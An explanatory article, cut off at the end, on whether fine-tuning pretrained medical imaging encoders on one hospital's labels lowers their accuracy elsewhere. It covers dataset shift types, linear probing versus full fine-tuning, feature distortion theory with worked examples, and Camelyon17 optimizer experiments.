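# Does fine-tuning on one hospital's data make pretrained medical imaging models less robust?

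## What it means for fine-tuning to erode robustness

Fine-tuning means further training a neural network that has already been trained on other data. In medical imaging, the network has usually been trained on a large, varied collection of images. It is then fine-tuned on a much smaller set labelled for one diagnostic task, often from a single hospital. Other hospitals may want to use the resulting model, which is robust to a change of hospital if it stays accurate on their images. The worry is that fine-tuning raises accuracy at the hospital that supplied the labels while lowering it elsewhere.

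Such a model has two parts. The encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the head, a small final layer, turns those features into a diagnosis or a score. The simplest kind, a linear head, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Pretraining shapes the encoder and often doesn't need images labeled with diagnoses. One common method, the masked autoencoder, hides about 75% of the patches of each image and trains the network to fill in the missing pixels (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis*, 2025). A model pretrained on data broad enough to serve many tasks is called a foundation model. *Foundation Models Meet Medical Image Interpretation* (Jiao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to Stanford University in 2021.

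Most pretrained encoders output features, not diagnoses, so someone has to attach a head and fit it to labelled cases. Hospitals use their own labels because expert annotation is expensive, privacy rules make it hard to pool images, and one site can rarely label enough cases to train a large network from scratch. Many teams also retrain the encoder, since its features may not suit the task. Phuntsho and colleagues give the example of the Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects in everyday photographs. It did not do well on the pancreas or the spine before fine-tuning, and its results on medical images improved considerably after researchers fine-tuned it on expert annotations.

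### Why images differ between hospitals

Castro and colleagues sorted the differences into five kinds in *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019). Acquisition shift comes from the equipment and the imaging protocol. *RadEdit* (2023), a study that stress-tests medical image models, lists resolution, contrast, patient positioning and the markings on the image as features that acquisition shift affects. In pathology, acquisition shift also includes differences in staining, because each laboratory dyes its tissue sections a little differently. Population shift means that the patients differ in characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity or diet, and manifestation shift means that the disease itself shows differently in the anatomy. Prevalence shift means that the disease is more common at one site. Annotation shift means that labelling rules or the annotators' experience differ, so two hospitals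 could give the same image different labels.

Patients' labels can change even when their health does not. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes the "Will Rogers" phenomenon in oncology, in which a more sensitive diagnostic tool causes patients to be reclassified from one disease stage to another.

Two hospitals usually differ in several of these ways at once. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) compares CheXpert, a chest X-ray collection from Stanford, with ChestX-ray14, a collection from elsewhere in the United States, and reports shifts in both technology and population. Images within a single dataset can also come from different scanners. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), the chest X-ray collection PadChest mixes images from two scanners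 in a 40:60 ratio, and the mammography collection EMBED includes images from six. A software update alone can change the images enough to affect a model.

Prevalence needs separate care because it can change some scores even when a model separates the sick from the healthy equally well. The F1 score, for example, combines the share of a model's alarms that are correct with the share of diseased cases it catches. A hypothetical classifier that catches 90% of diseased cases and correctly clears 80% of healthy ones has an F1 score of 0.86 when half the patients are ill. When one patient in twenty is ill, its score falls to 0.32 because false alarms outnumber true ones by about four to one. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) makes the general point for F1, accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient. The threshold for raising an alarm may also need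 resetting, as *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) notes in work on early tumours in Barrett's oesophagus.

AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. It does not depend on the ratio of diseased to healthy cases, so it is safer for comparing sites than metrics that do. It still depends on which diseased and healthy people a site has, since any decent model will get a high AUROC where the tumours are large and obvious.

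### What each method changes in the model

Full fine-tuning trains all the weights of the encoder and the head on the new labels. Linear probing freezes the encoder and trains only a linear head. In an experiment on lung nodules by Phuntsho and colleagues, full fine-tuning adjusted 46.3 million weights and linear probing adjusted 131,329.

LP-FT (linear probing then fine-tuning) first trains the head on the frozen encoder. It then trains all the weights, starting from that head, so the encoder never has to adjust to a head with random weights.

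Parameter-efficient tuning trains a small set of added or selected weights and keeps the rest frozen. One such method adds adapters, small modules inserted into the network that typically amount to 0.5–8% of the full model's weights. Another, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), learns a compact correction to the existing weight matrices.

Weight interpolation needs no further training. It takes the model before fine-tuning and the model after it and averages them, weight by weight.

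The gentler methods appeal to people who suspect that full fine-tuning distorts the model's features. In this kind of distortion, training changes the features of images similar to the training images but leaves those of other images largely unchanged, so a single prediction head no longer fits both.

### Three comparisons, two of which can show erosion

An internal test uses held-out images from the site or sites that supplied the training labels. An external cohort is a set of images from a hospital or dataset that supplied no training labels. Researchers can make three comparisons using these two kinds of test, and readers often confuse them.

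The most common comparison is between a model's internal and external scores. The external score is usually lower, and the size of the gap indicates how far the internal score overstates performance at another hospital. The gap can't show that fine-tuning reduced robustness, because the same encoder might have had an equal or larger gap if its weights had been frozen.

To test whether fine-tuning eroded robustness, the researcher has to compare the fully tuned model on the external cohort with a linear probe trained on the same labels, which leaves the pretrained encoder unchanged. Both models have a head fitted to the first hospital's data, so if the tuned model scores lower, changing the encoder reduced accuracy at the other hospital.

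The remaining comparison is between a model's external scores before any tuning and after it. The model must already be able to do the task, which rules out an encoder on its own. A vision-language model qualifies because it can score an image by matching it against written descriptions of the disease, and so does a classifier that already has a head from earlier training. This comparison measures the effect of the whole adaptation, including any training of the head. That matters because even a linear probe's head can learn shortcuts, cues such as a scanner mark that predict the label at one site but not elsewhere.

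Fine-tuning erodes robustness when a fully fine-tuned model performs worse on external data than the same encoder left frozen or unadapted. The invented numbers below show one linear probe and two possible outcomes of fully fine-tuning the same encoder.

| Invented model | Internal AUROC | External AUROC | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| Full fine-tuning, outcome A | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
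| Full fine-tuning, outcome B | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.16 |

In outcome A, fine-tuning has not eroded robustness, because the tuned model still beats the probe by 0.03 at the other hospital. Its performance drops further than the probe's, so researchers who reported only the drops might call it less robust. In outcome B, fine-tuning has eroded robustness, because the tuned model ends up 0.03 below the probe at the other hospital.

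The drops do carry some information. Write *I* for a model's internal score, *D* for its drop, and FT and LP for the fully tuned model and the linear probe. Erosion relative to the probe occurs exactly when

*D*(FT) − *D*(LP) > *I*(FT) − *I*(LP).

Fine-tuning erodes robustness only if the tuned model's extra loss exceeds its head start. The head start in the table is 0.07, and the extra loss is 0.04 in outcome A and 0.10 in outcome B, so only outcome B is erosion. Where the frozen features are poor, full fine-tuning gets such a large head start that erosion is very unlikely, even if the tuned model's performance drops sharply at other hospitals. The encoder therefore matters as much as the tuning method, and a result for one encoder may not hold for a better one.

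A large drop can still be a problem in outcome A. A hospital that bought the model expecting 0.95 and got 0.85 has good reason to fault the internal test rather than fine-tuning.

### Comparisons that test on the dataset they trained on

Many published comparisons of tuning methods don't test on an external cohort. An older example is *Comparison of fine-tuning strategies for transfer learning in medical image classification* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2024). They tried eight strategies on three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-19), all pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of non-medical images. The strategies included full fine-tuning, linear probing, LP-FT, unfreezing the layers gradually from either end, two penalties for moving away from the pretrained weights, and a rule that sets each layer's learning rate from its gradients. Across 24 combinations of eight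 datasets and three networks, they counted 14 in which LP-FT beat full fine-tuning and 2 in which linear probing did. On CheXpert with ResNet-50, full fine-tuning reached an AUROC of 87.7% and linear probing 79.9%.

These results mostly count against frozen encoders for internal accuracy with these networks. But the CheXpert images for training and evaluation all came from Stanford. The breast histology images came from three Portuguese hospitals, with 360 used for training and 40 from the same collection for evaluation, so each test image accounts for 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. Davila and colleagues acknowledge that they relied "solely on the original datasets' test sets", which may not represent performance on unseen data. Their results therefore provide the *I* terms of the inequality but none of the *D* terms.

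The one big exception is ISIC 2020, a collection of skin-lesion images of which 1.8% show melanoma. On this dataset, linear probing beat full fine-tuning on AUROC by about 12 points with ResNet-50 and 15 with DenseNet-121, but lost by 13 with VGG-19. The count of 2 leaves out the two large wins, apparently because it uses accuracy for this dataset. Calling every lesion benign would be about 98% accurate, as good as anything in the comparison. The two wins don't show that full fine-tuning makes models less robust, because they are internal scores too. Overfitting to a few hundred melanomas could produce them without any change of hospital.

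The review by Phuntsho and colleagues includes a newer experiment with the same gap. They trained a model to tell malignant from benign lung nodules on CT, using 6,163 three-dimensional image patches with clinical features, and compared four strategies over 20 epochs (passes through the training data). Full fine-tuning reached a best validation AUROC of 0.900, compared with 0.875 for gradual unfreezing, 0.826 for using different learning rates for different layers, and 0.595 for linear probing.

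The review's image patches come from LUNA25, a public challenge on lung nodules. *The LUNA25 Challenge*, the record of its development data, lists 555 malignant and 5,608 benign nodules, which matches the review's total of 6,163. The scans come from a screening trial that enrolled patients at 33 centres in the United States between 2002 and 2004. The training and validation nodules therefore come from the same multi-centre pool, so the review did not train on one hospital's data and test on another's. It also reports no score from outside the pool. A *best* validation score also slightly overstates performance, because it is the highest value that a run reached.

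The probe scored 0.595, where guessing gives 0.5, so the frozen features carried little usable information about malignancy, at least for a linear head. Full fine-tuning started 0.305 higher, so the tuned model would have had to fall to around 0.6 or below at other hospitals to show erosion. Phuntsho and colleagues reasonably take the result as a sign of how limited linear probing can be. They also warn that good linear-probe results on tidy benchmarks may overstate how robust frozen features are, and complain that most evaluations use curated, homogeneous datasets.

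Peeters, Obreja and colleagues later reported an external test of the LUNA25 challenge in *Benchmarking of AI and Radiologists for Indeterminate Lung Nodule Malignancy Risk Estimation*, published in June 2026. Teams developed their systems on the American nodules, and the organisers tested them on 156 malignant and 312 benign nodules from three European screening trials. On a subset of 300, the best system had an AUROC of 0.78, against an average of 0.70 for 65 radiologists.

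The gap of 0.12 between that 0.78 and the review's 0.900 does not measure a drop in performance, because the systems and the nodules differ. The organisers kept only nodules of 5–15 mm and matched benign to malignant ones by size, which removes one of the easiest cues. The 95% confidence interval is also wide, from 0.73 to 0.84. A difference of 0.03, like the one in the invented example, would not be detectable unless both models scored the same nodules and the analysis compared them case by case. Peeters and colleagues also compared the winning system with radiologists, not one tuning method with another. Testing for erosion on those European scans would require a fully tuned model and a linear probe, both built on the same encoder and trained with the same American labels.

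## How fitting one hospital's labels can damage pretrained features

Full fine-tuning can, in principle, make an encoder worse for other hospitals even when every label is correct and the images contain no misleading cues. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) gave the standard account of how this happens, in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They analysed a network simple enough for exact proofs, then tested whether the same thing happened in large image models, using no medical images.

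The simple network is

*f*(*x*) = *v* · *Bx*.

Here *x* is an image written as a list of numbers, the matrix *B* is the encoder, and *v* is the linear head. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that most reduces the squared error on the labelled images. For a single training image, the change to *B* is proportional to the error, to *v* and to *x*, so the weights in *B* that multiply a zero entry of *x* don't change. If a pattern is absent from all the training images, such as the grain of a scanner that the hospital doesn't own, fine-tuning doesn't change the encoder's response to that pattern.

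But the head multiplies the features of every image. Because it trains alongside the encoder, its weights come to fit the features that fine-tuning changed, and they can be badly wrong for the features that did not change.

### A worked example

Suppose an image consists of two numbers and the encoder produces a single feature. The correct answer is twice the first number plus twice the second, so the true weights are (2, 2). Pretraining has produced *B* = (0.707, 0.707), which points in the right direction and only needs scaling up. The first hospital supplies one labelled image, *x* = (1, 0) with *y* = 2, and the head starts at 0. The second hospital has the image *x* = (0, 1), for which the correct answer is also 2.

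Linear probing keeps *B* fixed and solves 0.707 × *v* = 2, which gives *v* = 2.83. Multiplying *B* by *v* gives (2, 2), so the probe is right at both hospitals, although it was trained on an image from only one.

Full fine-tuning changes *v* and *B*₁ (the first number in *B*) but not *B*₂, because the second number in the training image is zero. With very small steps, a limit known as gradient flow, the two weights change at the rates

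d*v*/d*t* = 2(2 − *vB*₁)*B*₁ and d*B*₁/d*t* = 2(2 − *vB*₁)*v*.

Multiplying the first rate by *v* and the second by *B*₁ gives the same expression, so *v*² and *B*₁² grow at the same rate. Therefore *v*² − *B*₁² stays at its starting value, 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Training stops when the model fits its one image, at *vB*₁ = 2. Together, these equations give *v*²(*v*² + 0.5) = 4, so *v* ≈ 1.33 and *B*₁ ≈ 1.51. For the second hospital's image, the model predicts 1.33 × 0.707 = 0.94 instead of 2.

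The error arises because fine-tuning changed the encoder as well as the head. *B*₁ more than doubled, so the head rose only to 1.33, but with *B*₂ unchanged it needed to reach 2.83 to predict (0, 1) correctly. Training for longer would not help, because if the head did reach 2.83, *B*₁ would be 2.92 and the model would predict 8.25 for the image it trained on. Stopping early would not help either, because the head rises steadily from 0 and the prediction for (0, 1) never exceeds 0.94. The general proof by Kumar and colleagues uses the same fact that the head and the encoder change together, so a fine-tuned model that starts with a poor head must get one group of images wrong.

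LP-FT starts fine-tuning from the probe's head, *v* = 2.83. The error on the training image is already zero, so the gradient is zero, the weights don't change, and the model stays correct at both hospitals. Starting from a head that is only close to the right value does some damage, but less than starting from one further away.

| Method | *v* | *B*₁ | *B*₂ | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
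|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 2.83 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2 | 2 |
| Full fine-tuning, head starts at 0 | 1.33 | 1.51 | 0.71 | 2 | 0.94 |
| Full fine-tuning, head starts at 2.5 | 2.53 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 2 | 1.79 |
| LP-FT | 2.83 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2 | 2 |

### When the argument applies

The probe needs good pretrained features to do better than full fine-tuning at the second hospital. The features in the example are perfect, but tilting them far enough reverses the result. With *B* = (0.6, 0.8), the probe predicts 2.67 for the second hospital's image and full fine-tuning predicts 1.08, so the probe is closer to the correct value of 2. With *B* = (0.5, 0.866), the probe predicts 3.46 and full fine-tuning predicts 1.19, so full fine-tuning is closer. A probe leaves the encoder's features unchanged, so it can't correct them if they are poor. The theorem shows that as the pretrained features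 approach the ideal ones, the probe's external error becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues also prove that when the features have some error, full fine-tuning fits the training hospital better, which explains its internal advantage.

The shift has to be large, meaning that external images contain directions that no training image contains. As a rough scale, Kumar and colleagues suggest 100 features and 10,000 input dimensions, of which the training images span about 5,000. Hospitals probably meet this condition least well. Two hospitals' chest X-rays have far more in common than a photograph and a sketch do, and much of what varies at the second hospital will also vary at the first.

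The starting head also has to be poor, as it is when researchers set it to zero or random values, which is the usual practice. LP-FT removes this condition, but the proof that it helps assumes perfect features, in which case linear probing alone already makes no external error and fine-tuning is unnecessary. Kumar and colleagues call this "just a first cut result" and could not bound the error of LP-FT with imperfect features, so the case for LP-FT depends on experiments.

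### The original experiments

Kumar and colleagues trained on six image collections and tested on ten shifted ones. The shifts included animal subtypes missing from the training set, photographs in place of sketches, and satellite images of Africa and Europe in place of North America. They chose learning rates and stopping points using only internal accuracy. On internal tests, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy, linear probing 82.9%, and LP-FT 85.7%. On the shifted images, full fine-tuning fell to 59.3%, linear probing to 66.2%, and LP-FT to 68.9%.

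The probe beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts, but most of its 6.9-point average lead comes from three of them. It won by 24 points on DomainNet, where the models trained on sketches, and by 18 points each on ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) and ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because they fool classifiers). On the other seven, its lead averaged only about 1 point. The probe was also 5 points better on DomainNet's internal test, so that result isn't a clean case of a trade-off.

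The satellite images are probably the closest in the set to a change of hospital, since the task stays the same and only the place changes. Full fine-tuning scored 56.5% on North America and 32.0% on the other continents, while the probe scored 49.1% and 36.6%. This is erosion as defined earlier, but the gap on the other continents is only 4.6 points, and the fine-tuned score there has a confidence interval of ±3.5 points.

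Full fine-tuning beat the probe on the two datasets designed to replicate their originals. It scored 92.3% to the probe's 82.7% on CIFAR-10.1, which closely resembles the CIFAR-10 photographs used for training, and led by about 2 points on ImageNetV2. It also did better when Kumar and colleagues used a worse encoder. On the shifted images of animal subtypes, the probe led by 82.2% to 77.8% with the MoCo-v2 encoder, but full fine-tuning led by 71% to 66% with its weaker predecessor, MoCo-v1. Both exceptions fit the theory, under which the probe should do better only when the encoder is good and the shift is large. A medical result in either direction is therefore compatible with the theory unless someone has separately measured the encoder's quality and the size of the shift.

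Kumar and colleagues ran two further tests of the mechanism. To rule out ordinary overfitting, they chose each method's stopping point and learning rate using the shifted test images themselves. Full fine-tuning improved to 61.3%, still below the probe's 67.1%. They also measured how far fine-tuning moved the features of each animal image. Features moved by 0.0188 on average for images like the training images and by 0.0167 for shifted images. This difference is in the predicted direction and statistically clear, but it is small. The theorem predicts no movement in directions absent from the training data, yet the shifted images' features moved 89% as far as the others. LP-FT moved the features of both groups nearly 20 times less than full fine-tuning did.

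### Does moving the features less protect accuracy?

A real encoder isn't linear, so changing it to fit one image usually affects others. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended the analysis with the neural tangent kernel, which approximates training as a small step away from the starting weights. In their formula, the change in any image's features is a sum with one term for each training image. Each term depends on the starting error on that training image, the weights of the starting head, and the kernel, which measures how much a weight change made for the training image also changes the other image's features. If the encoder is linear and the two images have nothing in common, the kernel is zero, and the formula reproduces the result of Kumar and colleagues. Otherwise, fitting the training images can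 also change the features of external images.

LP-FT moves features so little for two reasons that follow from the formula. First, the probe has already removed much of the starting error, as in the worked example. Second, it has made the head's weights larger, because the usual classification loss keeps falling as the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1. With a large head, a small change in the features changes the output a lot, so the encoder can fit the labels without moving far. The larger weights also worsen calibration, so predictions given a probability of 95% may be right much less often than that. Rescaling the outputs afterwards, called temperature scaling, can correct this.

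Tomihari and Sato ran their experiments on language models. Their analysis explains the small movement but does not establish whether small movement keeps a model accurate on shifted data.

CLIP is a vision-language model whose head can be built from short texts such as "a photo of a dog". In *Lipsum-FT*, Nam, Heo and Lee (2024) fine-tuned it on photographs from DomainNet and tested it on paintings, clip art, infographics and sketches. The features of these shifted images moved further than those of the photographs, the opposite of what feature distortion theory predicts. On ImageNet, the features of the original and shifted images moved about equally. LP-FT reduced the movement but lost accuracy on the shifted images. The table gives their results for CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder.

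| Method | Photographs (internal) | Average of the four other styles |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP before any training | 82.5% | 58.3% |
| Linear probing | 86.0% | 47.5% |
| LP-FT | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Full fine-tuning, head starts at zero | 87.7% | 53.0% |
| Full fine-tuning, head built from text | 88.5% | 54.7% |

The two comparisons that can show erosion give opposite results here. Even the best version of full fine-tuning left CLIP 3.6 points less accurate on the other styles than before any training, but 7.2 points more accurate than the linear probe did. The probe left the encoder untouched, so its 10.8-point loss comes entirely from replacing a head built from text with one fitted to photographs. Someone who saw only a fully tuned model's scores before and after training could easily blame the encoder for a loss caused by the new head.

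Kumar and colleagues and Nam and colleagues both trained CLIP's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and tested it on the same four shifted collections. Averaged across the four, the probe led full fine-tuning by 10 points in Kumar and colleagues' results (58% to 48%). In Nam and colleagues' results, full fine-tuning with a head that starts at zero led the probe by about 1 point (55.6% to 54.4%).

The training recipe is the most likely reason. Nam and colleagues used a low peak learning rate of 0.00001 and found that higher rates or more training steps reduced accuracy on shifted images. Kumar and colleagues tried three rates and kept the one with the highest internal accuracy, which may have favoured a higher rate. Any medical comparison that uses a single learning rate has the same weakness.

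Nam and colleagues propose that fine-tuning damages CLIP by disrupting the match between its image features and its text features. They scored images against 10,000 random strings of text before and after fine-tuning, and measured the average squared change in the scores. Among several existing methods for robust fine-tuning, those that changed the scores less also preserved accuracy on shifted images better. Their own method, Lipsum-FT, penalises the change directly, and they report that it outperformed those methods on DomainNet and ImageNet. The measure requires a text encoder, so it can't be used on medical encoders pretrained on images alone.

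### Background features that have nothing to do with the label

In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe a kind of damage that cannot occur in a linear network, so the theorem of Kumar and colleagues does not cover it. The images in the paper's theoretical model contain core features, which go with the label everywhere, and background features, which are unrelated to it. The paper proves that a two-layer network of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, does not learn to ignore the background features.

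During training, each unit comes to respond mainly to one class, such as tumour. A unit that outputs zero passes back no gradient, so almost all the updates to this unit's weights come from tumour images. Each update adds a little of everything in those images to the weights, including the background. Healthy images have the same background and would cancel this addition, but the unit outputs zero for them. In a linear network, healthy images also update the unit's weights, so the background additions cancel.

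The tumour unit ends up responding to both the tumour pattern and the background. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights are 1 for the tumour pattern and 0.8 for the background. At the training hospital both have strength 1, so a tumour produces an output of 1.8. At a hospital where the background has strength −1, the same tumour produces 0.2. In the setting that Zhang and colleagues analyse, the error at the training hospital shrinks towards zero while the error at other hospitals stays large.

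They also ran an experiment that bears on how hard robust features are to learn. It showed that features can agree almost perfectly on one collection of images and still differ on another. They trained fresh networks to copy the features of six robust pretrained encoders, including versions of CLIP, on the training images. In internal tests, linear probes on the copies were about as accurate as probes on the originals. On shifted versions of ImageNet, however, the copies had only about half of the originals' robustness advantage over ordinary networks, and they did worse still on wildlife-camera images and DomainNet.

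Zhang and colleagues' proofs cover networks trained from scratch. For pretrained encoders, they conjecture, with only preliminary evidence, that varied pretraining keeps the background features but stores them in a linear form that does less harm. If they are right, fine-tuning on one hospital's images might undo that benefit, though their proofs don't show that it does.

### Shortcuts

Feature distortion and contamination can both occur without shortcuts, which are cues that predict disease at only one site. A shortcut might arise if a hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine, so that the machine's mark on the image is correlated with disease. A model that relies on the mark will score well on held-out images from that hospital but raise false alarms at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone.

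In the two-number network, the first number now represents a true sign of disease, the second represents a scanner mark, and the correct answer is twice the first number. The pretrained encoder responds strongly to the sign and weakly to the mark, with *B* = (1, 0.1). The training patient has both, so *x* = (1, 1) and *y* = 2. Linear probing and full fine-tuning, with the head again starting at 0, both fit this image exactly, but they give the sign and the mark different weights.

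| Method | Weight on disease sign | Weight on scanner mark |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2 | 0 |
| Linear probing | 1.82 | 0.18 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.48 | 0.52 |

The probe can only scale the encoder's feature, so the mark's share of that feature stays as small as it was after pretraining. Full fine-tuning adds the same amount to both of the encoder's weights, because the sign and the mark are equally strong in the training image. For a healthy patient with the mark, the correct output is 0, but the fine-tuned model outputs 0.52 and the probe outputs 0.18.

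Freezing the encoder therefore limits the shortcut without removing it. The protection also depends on the encoder responding only weakly to the cue, which is not a safe assumption in pathology. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that the most prominent information in frozen features can be where a slide was digitised. A real encoder produces hundreds of features, and if one of them tracks the site closely, a linear head can give it as large a weight as the training labels justify. Zhang and colleagues likewise accept that the features of robust pretrained models may contain misleading correlations.

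LP-FT protects less against shortcuts than against distortion. It starts fine-tuning from a head that already fits the training labels, and a head that uses the scanner mark fits them very well. Training data in which the mark no longer correlates with the label would help more. With such data, even retraining the head alone may be enough. Tomihari and Sato cite work by Kirichenko and colleagues, who proposed retraining only the last layer as a low-compute way to reduce a model's dependence on misleading features.

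### What fine-tuning changes in medical encoders

*Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging* (2023) compares two networks, one pretrained on ImageNet and the other on RadImageNet, a collection of radiology images. After fine-tuning on the same knee images, the two networks were less alike, layer by layer, than before, and even less alike than two networks with random weights. Training on the same labels evidently doesn't make different encoders learn the same features. How much an encoder's features change is therefore a poor guide to whether the change is useful.

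Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Fine-Tuning Changes*, tried to describe the effect of fine-tuning in terms a radiologist would recognise. They computed radiomic descriptors, which are standard measurements of properties such as texture and intensity, for MRI scans of the prostate. They then trained a small two-layer network to predict the features of a prostate MRI foundation model's encoder from these descriptors. After fine-tuning the encoder, they kept the small network's first layer fixed and refitted only its second, linear layer to the new features. The difference between that layer's old and new weights shows which descriptors the encoder became more or less sensitive to.

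Wang and colleagues found consistent, task-dependent changes in sensitivity to texture and intensity across several diagnostic tasks. The study's abstract mentions no external cohort or accuracy at another hospital, so it is not evidence for or against erosion. The finding is still relevant because texture and intensity in MRI vary with the scanner and its settings. Greater sensitivity to them could mean that the encoder had learned to detect tumours better or had become more dependent on one hospital's machines.

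## Lymph node slides from five hospitals and the Camelyon17 experiments

Camelyon17-WILDS is a public benchmark for testing whether a tumour detector works on slides from a hospital that wasn't in its training data. Each image is a 96×96-pixel patch from a digitised slide of lymph node tissue, taken from a patient whose breast cancer may have spread. The model classifies each patch by whether it contains tumour. Three hospitals supply 302,436 patches for training and another 33,560 for internal tests. A fourth supplies 34,904 patches for validation, which is used for choices such as when to stop training, and a fifth supplies the final test. Tumour and normal patches are equally common, so guessing scores 50% and differences in prevalence don't distort accuracy. The hospitals probably differ mainly in how they stain their slides.

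These experiments train models on slides from a few hospitals rather than one, so the results apply only indirectly to a hospital that tunes a model on its own slides. A model trained on stains from three laboratories has some chance to learn that colour is a poor guide to cancer, but a model trained at one hospital has less chance to learn this.

The external score also depends on which hospital supplies the test data. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used the benchmark to study estimates of tumour prevalence. Its convolutional network was 96.6% accurate internally, but 78.7% accurate at one held-out hospital and 67.3% at the other. The network's predictions on the held-out patches averaged 0.339, although half of those patches contained tumour. Such a model leans towards calling tissue normal, and a hospital could recover some of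 the lost accuracy by lowering the threshold. Accuracy, the benchmark's usual score, doesn't show whether the threshold is badly placed or the features no longer separate tumour from normal tissue.

### How much the optimizer matters

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. AdamW first divides the gradient by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients usually are. If one weight's gradients are consistently 100 times larger than another's, SGD moves it about 100 times as far, while AdamW moves the two by similar amounts.

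In *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (2022), Kumar, Shen and colleagues compared the two on Camelyon17 and four non-medical datasets. They started from seven encoders pretrained on photographs and other general images, attached a head with random weights to each, and trained the whole model. For each combination they tried six learning rates, then chose the learning rate and the stopping point by internal accuracy. Kumar was also first author on the feature distortion paper.

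Internal accuracy on Camelyon17 was between 99.3% and 99.7% in every combination, while external accuracy ranged from 83.0% to 96.7% (see table). The ViT encoders are vision transformers, which cut an image into small squares and process them together. The other three are convolutional networks. The supervised ViT learned from labelled photographs and DINO from unlabelled ones. The last column shows results for training without momentum, which carries part of each training step over into the next.

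| Encoder | SGD | AdamW | SGD, first layer frozen | SGD, first layer frozen, no momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 86.8% | 95.7% | 94.3% | 93.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 83.2% | 95.9% | 96.5% | 96.7% |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 92.6% | 87.9% | 93.7% | 87.5% |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 86.9% | 91.9% | 90.6% | 93.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.0% | 89.5% | 88.1% | 96.0% |
| BiT ResNet-50 | 90.4% | 92.4% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
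| BiT ResNet-101 | 89.3% | 89.7% | 95.5% | 95.9% |

Switching optimizer had the biggest effect on the larger CLIP encoder, ViT-L/14. With SGD it scored 99.4% internally and 83.2% externally, so it misclassified about one external patch in six. With AdamW it scored 99.6% and 95.9%, or about one external error in 24 patches. SGD did just as well as AdamW when the first layer was frozen, at 99.6% and 96.5%. The three internal scores differ by only 0.2 points, so they would not have revealed the first model's much lower external accuracy.

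To explain their results, Kumar and colleagues measured the average size of the gradients in each layer before any fine-tuning. They expected large gradients in the head, because its weights were random. In the vision transformers and ConvNeXt, the first layer also had much larger gradients than the other pretrained layers. In a vision transformer, this layer converts each small square of pixels into a list of numbers, and it holds less than 1% of the weights. Kumar and colleagues attribute the problem to SGD's use of one learning rate for the whole network. A rate high enough to train the later layers changes the first layer too much, and a rate low enough to protect the first layer leaves the rest undertrained. AdamW largely avoids this because it scales each weight's step separately.

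If that is right, freezing the first layer should help SGD a lot and AdamW very little. Averaged over all seven encoders and five datasets, freezing it raised SGD's external accuracy from 72.0% to 76.7%, but AdamW's only from 76.0% to 76.5%.

In a separate experiment, Kumar and colleagues traced the large gradients to pretraining. They pretrained the same ResNet architecture once with SGD and once with AdamW. Only the AdamW version had larger gradients in the first layer than in the others, and it also did worse on shifted data when they fine-tuned it with SGD. Changing the architecture had a smaller effect. The worse performance on shifted data therefore seems to come largely from fine-tuning with a different optimizer from the one used in pretraining.

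The two BiT ResNets fit this account less well. Their pretraining used SGD, their first layers have no unusually large gradients, and AdamW gave them little or no advantage over SGD on average. Yet on Camelyon17, freezing their early layers raised external accuracy by 4.8 and 6.2 points. One possible reason is that early layers respond to colour and fine texture, which staining changes, so training them on three laboratories' stains may lower external accuracy regardless of gradient size. Kumar and colleagues did not test this explanation.

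The supervised ViT-B/16 is the clearest exception to AdamW's advantage. It scored 92.6% externally with SGD and 87.9% with AdamW. Removing momentum from the version of SGD with a frozen first layer lowered the same encoder's score by 6.2 points but raised ConvNeXt's by 7.9. Some of these differences may be due to chance. For CLIP ViT-B/16, Kumar and colleagues repeated the runs three times and give 90% confidence intervals of ±1.1 points for SGD and ±0.4 for AdamW, so the 8.9-point gap between the two is unlikely to be due to chance. Other experiments on the benchmark show much larger variation between runs. Choosing the learning rate by internal accuracy adds to the uncertainty, because the candidate rates may differ by only a tenth of a point in internal accuracy but by several points in external accuracy.

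The effect of full fine-tuning therefore depends on the optimizer. On one encoder, with the same labels and a learning rate chosen from six in each case, changing the optimizer moved the external score by almost 13 points. A paper that reports harm from full fine-tuning has tested one training setup, and a different optimizer might reverse the result.

### Comparing the tuned models with a frozen encoder

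The table doesn't include a frozen encoder, so it can't show erosion on its own. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe on frozen CLIP ViT-B/16 features using the full Camelyon17 training set. It scored 98.2% internally and 92.9% externally. The next table compares it with the fully tuned versions of the same encoder from Kumar and colleagues.

| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Internal | External | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
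| Linear probe | 98.2% | 92.9% | 5.3 |
| Full fine-tuning, SGD | 99.4% | 86.8% | 12.6 |
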